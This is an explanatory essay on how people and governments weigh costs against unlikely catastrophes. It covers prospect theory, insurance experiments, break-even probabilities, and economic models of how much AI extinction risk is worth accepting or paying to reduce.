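The best-known false alarm about AI concerned harms much milder than catastrophe. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote text, but held back the full version for fear that people would misuse it, for example to produce fake news. Headlines described the model as too dangerous to release. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full one that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still bring up the episode when a company calls a model dangerous.

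The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence than the critics suggest. OpenAI had not predicted one or given a probability, and someone who saw a 10% chance of serious misuse would have had little reason to change her mind. The delay was also a precaution with fairly few drawbacks. But the critics are right to be wary, because a company can attract customers and investors by making its product sound powerful. A vague warning also carries little risk for the company, which can take credit for it whether or not harm follows. If companies make ten such announcements and no harm follows, listeners have better grounds for doubt, as the ratio of 0.35 suggests.

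A company can answer this criticism by tying its warning to a condition that others can check, such as "If our model can break into a well-defended test network without human help, we will not release it until outside experts have tested our safeguards." A sceptic can accept that rule without accepting anyone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The company raises no alarm unless the model breaks in, and outsiders can then see whether the company keeps its word. This rule is close to the trigger that Neustadt and Fineberg wanted for swine flu, and it has the same weakness, because a dangerous ability might appear too late for anyone to respond.

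Testing whether a warning's condition has been met also doesn't test whether a catastrophe would follow. If a model breaks into a test network, that shows it can do so, but not that releasing it would lead to a catastrophe. The company may also be tempted to rewrite the condition as its model gets close to meeting it, so outsiders need to see both the original wording and the test results. A warning can also contain the word "if" without giving a usable test. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for example, doesn't name a test that anyone could run before it was too late.

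## Why do people often prefer to avoid the certain cost?

A legislator can trust a warning, remember the probability correctly and still vote against paying for the precaution. In many experiments, people pay several times the expected loss to remove an unlikely danger, and the best-known theory of how people choose between risks also predicts that they will overpay. The usual explanation for forgoing precautions is that people ignore small probabilities. They sometimes do, but given this evidence, something else must explain why towns go without protections such as levees.

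### Prospect theory

Prospect theory describes how people choose between risks, whether or not they choose well. In the version in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992), people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a starting point, usually what they have now. Two formulas then predict their choice.

The first converts money into how good or bad it feels. A loss of x dollars has the value:

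−2.25 × x^0.88

Because the exponent is below one, each additional dollar lost hurts slightly less than the one before, so losing $100 feels about 7.6 times as bad as losing $10. The 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to hurt more than an equal gain pleases.

The second formula converts a stated probability, p, into the weight that people give it when they choose a risk of loss:

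w(p) = p^0.69 ÷ (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

Probability weighting is the tendency to treat a stated probability as larger or smaller than it is. People give a 10% chance a weight of about 17%, and a 50% chance a weight of about 45%.

Suppose someone faces a 10% chance of losing $100 and can remove it by paying $10. Both options are losses, so the 2.25 applies to both and can be left out. The sure loss feels like 10^0.88, or 7.6. The possible loss of $100 feels like 100^0.88, or 57.5, which becomes 9.8 when multiplied by the weight of 17%. The gamble feels worse, so the theory predicts that she will pay. If the chance is 50% and the price is $50, the sure loss comes to 31.3 and the gamble to 26.1, so the theory predicts that she will accept the risk rather than pay.

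| Chance of losing $100 | Weight | How bad the gamble feels | Sure loss on offer | How bad it feels | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 2.3 | $1 | 1.0 | Pay |
| 10% | 17% | 9.8 | $10 | 7.6 | Pay |
| 50% | 45% | 26.1 | $50 | 31.3 | Gamble |
| 90% | 77% | 44.6 | $90 | 52.4 | Gamble |

The theory predicts that people will gamble when the probability of the loss is above a threshold of just under one in four, and accept the certain cost when it is below. This fits the disease problem, where most people refused to accept 400 certain deaths and gambled on a two-in-three chance of 600. But a flood with a 1% yearly chance is far below the threshold, and so are most experts' estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, so the theory predicts that people will willingly accept the certain cost in these cases.

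Loss aversion doesn't change this as long as people see both options as losses. It matters more if someone sees the danger as a normal part of life, because paying then feels like a loss and being protected feels like a gain. Removing a 10% chance of losing $100 has a value of 10.7 for him (gains have a slightly different weighting formula), but paying $10 has a value of −17.1, so he refuses. At 1%, the protection has a value of 3.2 and paying $1 has a value of −2.25, so he still pays.

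Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers from the choices of 25 graduate students, whom they paid a flat fee. The typical student would pay $14 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $400, although the expected loss was only $4. Twenty-two of the 25 avoided risk when a loss was unlikely and took it when a loss was likely, and did the reverse with gains. The formula fits best for probabilities between 5% and 95%, so the 1% row in the table is less reliable.

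Below that range it leads to strange predictions. For example, it gives a one-in-a-million chance a weight of 72 in a million. *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2009) shows that people who followed such formulas would insure fully against any loss that was rare enough, even at unfair prices, which real people don't do. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them.

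Many people also neglect unlikely risks outside the laboratory. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) cites an official estimate that only 17% of the residents worst affected by Hurricane Harvey had flood insurance.

### Learning the odds from experience

Most homeowners know whether their street has flooded but have never seen a table of flood probabilities. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested whether people choose differently when they learn about risks from experience rather than from stated odds. Half of the 100 students in the study, which took place in Israel, read the odds on a screen. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each one as often as they liked to see what it produced, before making a single choice for real money.

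In one problem, students chose between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, an expected loss of 3.2. Of the 25 who read the odds, 16 took the sure loss, as prospect theory predicts. Of the 25 who learned the odds by clicking, only 7 did.

The students who clicked typically did so only about 15 times, or seven times per button. Someone who samples a 10% risk seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. Across all six problems, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied. Similarly, if a flood plain has a 1% chance of flooding each year, about three-quarters of the people who have lived there for 30 years will never have seen it flood.

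Fox and Hadar objected that this may be bad luck in sampling, since a student who never saw the loss had no reason to fear it. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events by more than their samples can explain. If Fox and Hadar are right, telling people the true odds should correct the neglect. But the correction may not last. Chaudhry and colleagues cite several studies in which people who had been told the odds came to rely on their own experience instead. The button experiment also involved at most 64 cents, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in a decision about a house.

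People can know about an AI catastrophe only from descriptions, which on this evidence should make them overweight the risk. But they also have plenty of experience with AI, nearly all of it harmless. If each release of a new model carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, an engineer who had worked on 20 releases would have had a 98% chance of seeing nothing go wrong. She might feel she knew from experience that releases were safe.

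### Some ignore the risk and others overpay

An average can also hide two opposite reactions. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, asked people to bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. On average, people bid close to the expected loss, except when the probability was 1%. The expected loss was then four cents, and some people bid nothing while others bid much more. When the researchers raised the loss to $40, the same split appeared and lasted through 50 rounds.

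Some members of a group may ignore a small probability while others exaggerate it. If half of a council sees no danger and the other half would pay almost anything to avoid it, the council's average view may look moderate even though no member holds that view.

People remain split when the stakes are higher. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (2012) describes an experiment with large sums and very small risks, in which many people wouldn't pay anything for insurance and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the researchers described the risk only vaguely, fewer people offered nothing and the rest offered more, but making that vague probability a thousand times larger had almost no effect on their offers. What people would pay depended much more on how worried they were than on how likely they thought the loss was. This gives forecasters of AI catastrophe a reason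 to be modest about how much their estimates will influence spending. The estimates of the sceptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration differed by a factor of about 170, and a legislator who reacts like these participants would spend about the same after hearing either one.

Researchers disagree about whether rare losses get less attention than common ones. In the experiments in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One proposed explanation was that people don't bother to protect themselves against losses below some threshold probability. But Laury, McInnes and Swarthout found the opposite in *Insurance Decisions for Low-Probability Losses*, after redesigning the experiment to remove possible flaws in earlier ones. When they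 held the expected loss and the insurer's mark-up constant, people bought more insurance against the less likely losses.

If Laury and colleagues are right, people who don't insure their homes may have reasons that are absent from laboratory experiments. After Hurricane Harvey, for example, the US government paid more than $1.2 billion in housing assistance, and a homeowner who expects such help has less reason to buy insurance. That reason would not apply to human extinction, because nobody could expect a government to compensate them afterwards.

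### Costs now and benefits later

The cost of a precaution also usually comes before the benefit. Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now than to what happens later. Suppose the town must pay $1 million this year for a levee that will save an expected $2.4 million next year. A councillor who values anything after this year at 40% of its full amount counts that saving as $960,000, so she votes against the levee.

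She would, however, approve a payment of $1 million next year for the same saving the year after. Both amounts are in the future, so she counts the cost as $400,000 and the saving as $960,000. When next year arrives, the cost is immediate again and she changes her mind. This could happen every year, so that she never builds the levee even though she sincerely supports it.

The reversal distinguishes present bias from simply caring less about the future. Someone who discounted every year of delay by the same percentage would vote the same way on both proposals. The reversal also suggests that asking the councillor to vote today to commit next year's budget could help.

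A related habit is narrow bracketing, in which people consider one short period at a time. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that a homeowner may dismiss a 1% yearly risk without noticing that it amounts to about 10% over ten years in the house. Even people who think about the longer period tend to underestimate how the risk accumulates. People also ignore a disaster before it happens, worry about it just afterwards, and then gradually forget it, so a town may find it easiest to approve a levee soon after a flood.

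Present bias and narrow bracketing are hard to tell apart by observing behavior, since either could lead someone to put off buying insurance every year. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because stating the risk over 30 years corrects narrow bracketing but doesn't make a distant benefit feel as valuable as an immediate one.

### The size of the loss

Many people also react too weakly to differences in scale. Ozdemir and Morone (2012), in *Black Swan Protection*, first had 96 students in Germany earn between 200 and 500 units of experimental money. They then asked 48 of the students how much they would pay to insure it. The average offers were:

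| Chance of loss | Lose half the money | Lose all the money |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 103 | 131 |
| 1% | 106 | 136 |

Doubling the loss raised the average offer by about 28%, but doubling the probability raised it by only about 3%. A student who multiplied the loss by its probability would have doubled the offer in both cases. The offers were also far larger than the expected loss, which was never more than 5 units. The method may have inflated them, since a computer drew the insurance price at random between zero and everything the student had earned, which could have made large offers seem normal.

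The other 48 students only had to accept or refuse insurance priced at the expected loss, and they responded more to the probability of the loss than to its size. So a legislator who votes yes or no on a fixed budget may consider different things from one who proposes the budget.

Insensitivity to scale means that concern for human lives grows much more slowly than the number of victims. If Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88 applied to deaths, eight billion deaths would feel about 2,700 times as bad as one million, even though there would be 8,000 times as many victims. They estimated that exponent from choices about money, so the calculation shows only how the effect could work.

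Extinction also raises the question of whether to count the people who might have lived later. Suppose one catastrophe kills 99% of the world's eight billion people and another kills everyone. Measured by immediate deaths, the second is only about 1% worse. Someone who also counts future generations could think it far worse, because survivors of the first could rebuild.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied how 2,507 people, drawn from the British and American public and from British students, think about human extinction. The participants thought that extinction needs to be prevented, but did not think it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wipes humanity out but allows it to recover. Schubert and colleagues conclude that an important reason is that people focus on the immediate death and suffering rather than the long-term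 consequences. Participants did find extinction uniquely bad when it meant giving up a utopian future.

This finding suggests why an argument based on future generations may persuade fewer people than its proponents expect. It doesn't explain why anyone would refuse a precaution against extinction, because eight billion deaths would be reason enough for most people to take it. Campaigners can usually leave future generations out, since the risk to people alive today is already a strong argument if the probability of extinction is not negligible.

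### Stretching the time span

One remedy for narrow bracketing is to state the risk over a longer period. Chaudhry and colleagues tested it by giving people $95 and offering a choice between a sure loss of 45 cents and a 1% chance of losing $45. Half read that the chance of a loss was 1% in one play, and the other half read that the chance of at least one loss in 30 plays was 26%. Later studies presented the same choice as flood insurance, with one year in place of one play.

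| Study | People | Took the sure loss when told 1% | Increase when told 26% over 30 plays or years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract gamble | 1,076 | 58.4% | 11.7 points |
| Flood insurance | 2,076 | 62.2% | 15.2 points |
| Flood insurance, with money carried over between rounds | 1,051 | 55.5% | 12.5 points |
| Flood insurance, among people in flood-prone areas | 1,019 | 72.0% | 5.7 points |

(The percentages are estimates for the first of 15 rounds.) The larger number led more people to pay in every study. The effect did not fade over the rounds or disappear after people had seen a loss, which is encouraging because experience might have been expected to remove it. The effect was smallest among people who live with a real risk of flooding, who were also the most willing to pay without seeing the larger number. Only one participant in a hundred played for real money, though all knew they might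 be chosen.

More than half of the people who read only the 1% figure still took the sure loss, so the group did not generally ignore small probabilities.

A 26% chance over 30 years looks alarming beside one year's insurance premium, but a homeowner who wants 30 years of protection has to pay the premium 30 times. In the first study, 30 premiums would come to $13.50, which equals the expected loss over 30 plays. An honest leaflet that gives the risk over 30 years should therefore also give the cost over 30 years, and that might well shrink the effect of using the longer period.

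A longer period does not always help either. In the last two studies, Chaudhry and colleagues separated the size of the number from the length of the period and found that people responded less to a given increase in probability when the period was long. After all, a 26% chance over 200 years is a much smaller yearly risk than a 26% chance over 30 years.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe mostly cover long periods. If a forecaster puts the chance at 10% by 2100, the risk over a four-year term in office is roughly 0.6%. Neither figure is misleading if she names the period, but a senator who cares mainly about the next election will find the smaller one easier to dismiss.

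### Making the risk feel personal

A second approach is to make a danger feel close. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people write a story about their own lives in which some disaster or policy failure has happened. Participants first answer questions about themselves, and a language model then writes an opening set in their circumstances. Whenever they pause while continuing the story, the model suggests a few words that they can accept or ignore.

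The researchers ran two experiments with American adults. In the first, with 1,007 participants, one group used the machine to write about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut research training grants. In the second, with 894 participants, the topic was a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted daily life. In both, one comparison group read a professionally written story on the same general subject, and another used the machine to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

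The effects below are in standard deviations. An effect of 0.5 would lift an average person above roughly 69% of the comparison group.

| | Felt closer, compared with reading | Felt closer, compared with unrelated writing | Policy attitudes, compared with reading | Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
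| Satellite cybersecurity | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

When people wrote about themselves, both dangers felt closer by almost the same amount, but policy support clearly rose only for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. In the science experiment, the people who knew least about the subject changed their attitudes most, which fits this explanation. But the two experiments also measured attitudes differently. The science experiment used only two questions, including how much people had personally benefited from American science, while the satellite experiment used seven, including whether they would vote against a politician who proposed cuts.

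The researchers collected all the answers immediately after the writing, so nobody knows whether the participants felt the same a week later or whether any of them voted differently. Some participants also complained that they had become absorbed in their own predicament and lost sight of the policy, and one called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

That last complaint would probably be more common with human extinction from AI, because a story in which everyone dies is harder to connect to daily life than an evening when your bank card stops working. Many of the satellite participants were surprised by how much they depended on satellites. Still, the satellite result gives some reason to expect that personal scenarios could shift opinion on less extreme AI risks, at least while most people have not yet taken sides.

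But people can feel close to a danger without knowing how likely it is. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the machine could make an invented threat feel just as real. A campaigner who uses such stories should also give the probability, so that readers don't assume a danger is likely because the story is vivid.

### Error or a difference in values?

The people in these experiments who refused to pay were not necessarily making a mistake. In Chaudhry's flood studies, the standard premium equalled the expected loss, so someone who neither liked nor disliked risk had no reason to prefer either option. About 62% bought insurance when shown the one-year figure, and about 77% when shown the 30-year figure. The presentation of the risk therefore determined the choice for roughly 15 people in every 100, which makes it hard to describe their choice as a firm preference. The 23 in every 100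 who refused even when shown the 30-year figure of 26% may simply have preferred to keep their money.

Paying no attention to a rare danger can also be sensible. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, point out that finding out the odds takes time and effort. A homeowner who expects the odds to be too small to matter may reasonably not look. This defence is weaker for a legislator, who has staff to research the odds and whose decision affects millions of people. In the hurricane experiment in *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, the researchers told participants the odds, and 63% made choices consistent with expected utility theory, economists' standard account of rational choice. Some may have been following a simpler rule that happened to give the same results.

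The judgements about extinction are even harder to call errors. Some philosophers hold that people who never come into existence lose nothing, so on their view a catastrophe that kills everyone is not vastly worse than one that kills nearly everyone. A participant who held this view after careful thought would give the same answer as one who had never considered future generations. A researcher would have to point out the long-term consequences and see who changed their mind to tell the two apart.

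Discounting the future can be a matter of values, as when someone prefers a clinic today to a levee that may bring no benefit for decades. But a councillor who every year approves a levee for the following year, then cancels it when payment is due, is failing by her own standards.

It is also risky to explain a person's choice from the theory alone. Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor (2019), in *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes*, measured the risk attitudes of 1,730 people, including their loss aversion and probability weighting, and used the results in 17 standard models to predict whether they would buy insurance. The models, including prospect theory, predicted poorly. An adviser who wants to know why a senator rejected a precaution will therefore learn more by asking what would change his vote than by assuming he has a known bias.

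## How probable must a catastrophe be to justify a certain cost?

A senator who asks how likely a disaster would have to be before he paid for a precaution can find the answer by division. A precaution is worth its cost if:

fall in probability × loss > cost

The levee costs $1 million a year and the flood would do $300 million of damage, so to justify its cost, the levee has to cut the yearly chance of a flood by at least 1/300, or 0.33 percentage points. It cuts the chance by 0.8 points, more than twice the required amount.

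The levee removes 80% of the risk. Assuming it removes the same share however large the risk is, the break-even probability is the cost divided by 80% of the loss, or 0.42% a year. A town should build the levee only if it puts the annual chance of a flood above 0.42%. A leaky levee that cost the same but removed only 20% of the risk would have a break-even probability of 1.67% a year, and the town should reject it even though the river is just as dangerous.

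### The value of a statistical life

To apply the rule to a catastrophe that kills people, we have to express deaths in dollars. Economists do this by looking at what people pay to reduce small risks of dying, not by asking what a person would accept in exchange for certain death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to cut their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million.

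Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* explains that researchers estimate the value of a statistical life from surveys or from behaviour, such as what people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million per death prevented, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

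The United States has about 335 million people. At $10 million per life, cutting the chance that they all die by 0.1 percentage points saves 335,000 lives on average and is worth about $3.4 trillion. Cutting it by 0.001 percentage points is worth about $34 billion.

Assigning a fixed dollar value to each life works only for small changes in risk. At $10 million each, all American lives together come to $3,350 trillion, more than 100 times what the country produces in a year. A family that would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk can't pay $1 million to remove a 1-in-10 risk.

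### How much does the measure help?

The table gives the break-even point for measures of different cost, at $10 million a life and counting only American lives.

| Cost of the measure | Fall in risk needed (percentage points) | Share it must remove if the risk is 10% | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.0003 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| $100 billion | 0.003 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |
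| $1 trillion | 0.03 | 0.3% | 3% | 30% |
| $5 trillion | 0.15 | 1.5% | 15% | Never worth it |

These shares look small, but a measure that removes none of the risk isn't worth any money, and p(doom) doesn't show how much of the risk a measure would remove. Suppose an official with a credence of 20% considers a reporting rule that would remove one ten-thousandth of the risk. That rule is worth $67 billion. A sceptic with a credence of 0.12% considers a testing rule that would remove a tenth of the risk, and that rule is worth $402 billion. The sceptic has reason to pay six times as much as the official, although he thinks a catastrophe is far less likely.

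Estimates of what a measure would achieve are also much rarer than estimates of the danger. Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They say it would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would be worth $646 billion, even with the lowest official value of a life and with future benefits discounted by 7% a year.

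To support the figure of 0.1 points, they ask readers to imagine thousands of worlds like ours, and they think it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. On the same cautious assumptions, the package is not worth its cost if the true figure is below about 0.06 points, which a reader could easily find plausible too. Their best guess is 0.5 points. With that figure and less cautious assumptions, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

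Their argument is stronger for pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% is therefore worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost. They still have to guess how well the measures would work, but they can estimate the size of the danger from the historical record, whereas for AI they have to guess both.

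### How much risk is faster growth worth?

A government could also ask whether to allow a technology at all. The cost of banning it would then include all the growth it would have brought. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) presents two simple models of this choice. In the first, AI makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones, an economist at Stanford, made up the 1% for illustration.

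He values a year of life at about $250,000, six times what an average American consumes in a year. If the yearly risk is 1%, using the AI for another year therefore has an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption (1% of six years' worth) and a gain of 10%, so people should use it. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% and they should stop at once.

As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying, so a year of life becomes worth more. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People would then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33% chance of extinction. At a coefficient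 of 2, well-being has a ceiling, and they would stop after four and a half years, when they were 57% richer and had accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

In the second model, society faces the whole risk on the day it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the largest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and half the usual death rate |
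|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The 7.1% limit on acceptable risk follows from the ceiling on how much wealth can improve life. On Jones's numbers, if life today is worth 6, life with infinite wealth is worth only 7. People who would otherwise stay at today's income should accept a risk of up to one in seven, because a six-in-seven chance of 7 is worth the same as a certain 6. But ordinary growth will bring half of that improvement without AI, which halves the limit to one in fourteen.

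The benefit of longer lives has no such ceiling. If AI halved the death rate, people would live for 200 years on average instead of 100. Both that gain and the loss from a catastrophe are measured in years of life. So the argument for taking a large risk depends much more on medicine than on wealth, at least for people whose risk aversion is 2 or more.

Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people would think it is worse, and would therefore accept less risk. He also compares only two options, adopting the AI and never adopting it. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends his model to allow for a pause to work on safety and for growth from other sources, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

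Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far more cautious answer than Jones does. Assuming risk aversion of 2, growth of 10% and a discount rate of 3%, they find that society should accept at most about a 1 in 117,000 chance of immediate extinction. Jones's limit under similar assumptions was 4.9%, or about 1 in 20.

Most of this gap comes from different assumptions about how good life already is. In Jones's model, infinite wealth would make life today one-sixth better. Growiec and Prettner assume that life is worth living only above a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume roughly 47,000 times that minimum. Infinite wealth would then make life better by only one part in 47,000, which justifies hardly any risk. Jones's assumption is easier to defend because he based it on what people pay to stay alive. Growiec and Prettner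 also leave out longer lives, which made the biggest difference in Jones's results. But with risk aversion of 1, they too find that large risks can be worth accepting, up to 45% if AI brings growth of 30%.

### How much should a country spend?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much a country should pay to make it safer. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a death rate of around 0.3%.

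In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone ten years from now, and half of that risk is removable. Spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the ten years, which would leave a risk of 0.67%. The calculation counts only the lives of people alive today.

The answer changes a lot with the assumptions, which Jones shows by varying one at a time:

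| Assumption changed | Best spending (share of yearly output) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes a fifth of the removable risk instead of half | 7.2% |
| Future people count as much as one more present generation | 29.5% |

Jones also gives a simple test for whether to spend anything. In his main case, the removable risk is 0.5%, and the rest of an average life is worth about 120 years of consumption by the time the danger comes, so removing that risk is worth 0.6 years of output. Multiplying this by the ten years, and by the half of the risk that spending a year's output would remove, gives 3. Spending is worthwhile only if the result is above 1. If the money worked a fifth as well, or if the removable risk were 0.1%, the result would be 0.6 and the right amount to spend would be zero.

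Since nobody knows the inputs, Jones ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs. These results depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they don't establish a one-in-three chance that spending is pointless. He treated every level of effectiveness from nearly zero to nearly complete as equally likely, and there is no experimental evidence on whether that is too optimistic or too pessimistic.

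In the main case, the United States would spend about $4.5 trillion a year. Shulman and Thornley, who tried to list actual projects, suggest that work on AI safety and governance might cost up to $10 billion over a decade. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is a reason to doubt that anyone could spend trillions usefully in the next few years. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he can't say exactly what the right number is. His result is better support for spending much more than for spending any particular sum.

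### How certain is the certain cost?

The costs in these calculations are also estimates. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson compared the predicted and actual costs of 28 regulations. The predicted total cost was too high for 14 of them and too low for 3. Often it was too high because the rule had less effect than officials expected, in which case they had probably overestimated its benefits too. So the overestimates of cost don't show that the rules were better value than they seemed.

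An error in estimating compliance costs usually matters less than the disagreement about the risk. If a testing law turns out to cost $30 billion instead of $10 billion, it must reduce the risk by three times as much to be justified. In the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, the sceptics' and the concerned forecasters' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of about 170.

Delay is different, because nobody can look up what AI would have achieved without it. A year's delay might sacrifice almost nothing if the next models turn out to be slightly better assistants, but millions of people might die if those models would have found a cure for heart disease. People who call for a pause sometimes treat the catastrophe as real and the cure as speculation, and their opponents often do the reverse. The catastrophe and the cure are both forecasts about the same technology, and a system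 powerful enough to threaten everyone would probably be powerful enough to do a lot of medical research.

### The case against delay

About 60 million people die every year, most of them from diseases that better medicine might one day cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that these deaths should weigh heavily in the decision to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He considers Russian roulette the wrong comparison because a person who declines to play is safe, whereas everyone alive today will die even if superintelligence is never built.

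Suppose a woman has 40 years left to live, and a successful superintelligence would give her 1,400. If the only alternative is never to build it, building it raises her life expectancy unless the chance of catastrophe is above 97%. Bostrom's simplest model gives a limit this high. The model ignores who gains and who loses, and it values the thousandth year of life as much as the coming year, so it isn't meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. But when he allows for safety research, discounting and the declining value of extra years, he still finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

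Other arguments also favour speed. People who are old or ill have the most to lose from waiting, and they are already the worst off. If a careful company stops, a careless one may take the lead. Safety researchers may also learn more from advanced models than from today's, so a pause now could waste time that would be more useful later. Bostrom therefore favours moving quickly to a very capable AI in many cases, then pausing briefly before releasing it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

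However, the 97% comes from comparing superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever, a choice few governments face. They can decide whether to wait another year, and the break-even rule gives a very different result for that decision.

Delaying superintelligence by a year would lose at most 60 million lives, assuming it would have prevented every death that year. A catastrophe would kill eight billion people. The delay saves more lives than it loses if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 60 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence would have prevented only a quarter of the deaths, the threshold is about 0.19 points. Counting the 1,400 years of life each person would lose doesn't change these thresholds, because people who die in a catastrophe lose those years too.

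These figures are averages, so they don't apply equally to everyone. A man with a 10% chance of dying this year would gain from waiting only if it cut the risk of catastrophe by about ten percentage points, so he could reasonably oppose a pause that a healthy 20-year-old should support. The calculation also counts only people who are alive now. Bostrom's does too, and he notes that it leaves out the aim of minimising the risk to humanity as a whole, along with other things that matter to the decision.

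Some readers think the restriction makes the exercise useless. A commenter on the LessWrong posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calls it technically correct but almost irrelevant to policy, and expects people to quote it as a vague argument for speed. The reply there is that the interests of people now alive are one part of a fuller moral view, and that examining one part at a time helps. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects more strongly in *Full speed ahead*, where he calls accelerating AI an abhorrent position in present circumstances.

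Even someone who disagrees with the paper can use it to see what a supporter of delay has to show. Under its assumptions, a pause that reduces the risk by two percentage points a year saves lives, but one that reduces it by only a tenth of a point may well cause more deaths than it prevents.

### Waiting for information

One reply to the case against delay doesn't depend on future generations. A government that waits can still release the AI next year, but it can't undo a release that ends in catastrophe. Economists have studied the same problem with investment in factories. According to *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a firm that can't recover its investment should generally demand more than a positive expected profit before it commits, because by waiting it may learn whether the investment will be profitable.

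Suppose releasing a new AI system would bring benefits of $1 trillion if it is safe and cause losses of $5 trillion if it isn't, and the chance that it is unsafe is 10%. Releasing it now has an expected value of $900 billion minus $500 billion, or $400 billion, so releasing it is better than abandoning it.

Now suppose a year of testing would cost $100 billion, including the benefits lost in that year, and would reveal for certain whether the system is safe. The government would release the system only if it was safe, so it would have a 90% chance of gaining $1 trillion. After subtracting the cost of testing, the expected gain is $800 billion. This is twice the expected gain from releasing the system now, even though releasing it now would also be worthwhile on average.

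The gain comes entirely from what the government learns from the test. If it learns nothing, it ends up with $300 billion and would have done better not to wait. A test that never rejects a safe system is worth the delay if it catches more than a fifth of unsafe ones, because a fifth of the $500 billion expected loss is $100 billion, which is what the delay costs. So advocates of a pause make a much stronger case if they explain what people will learn during it and how they will use that knowledge.

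*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) makes the same point about AI safety research. Gan models a company that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below about 1% and to reach each stage of development no more than 12 months late. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so the company has at most 30 months.

Without protection, the final system's monthly risk would be about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research would have to halve the risk almost six times. Each halving takes about three months with all the company's computers working on it, so the research needs at least 17 months, which fits within the 30. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, it needs 34 months and the company can't keep both promises.

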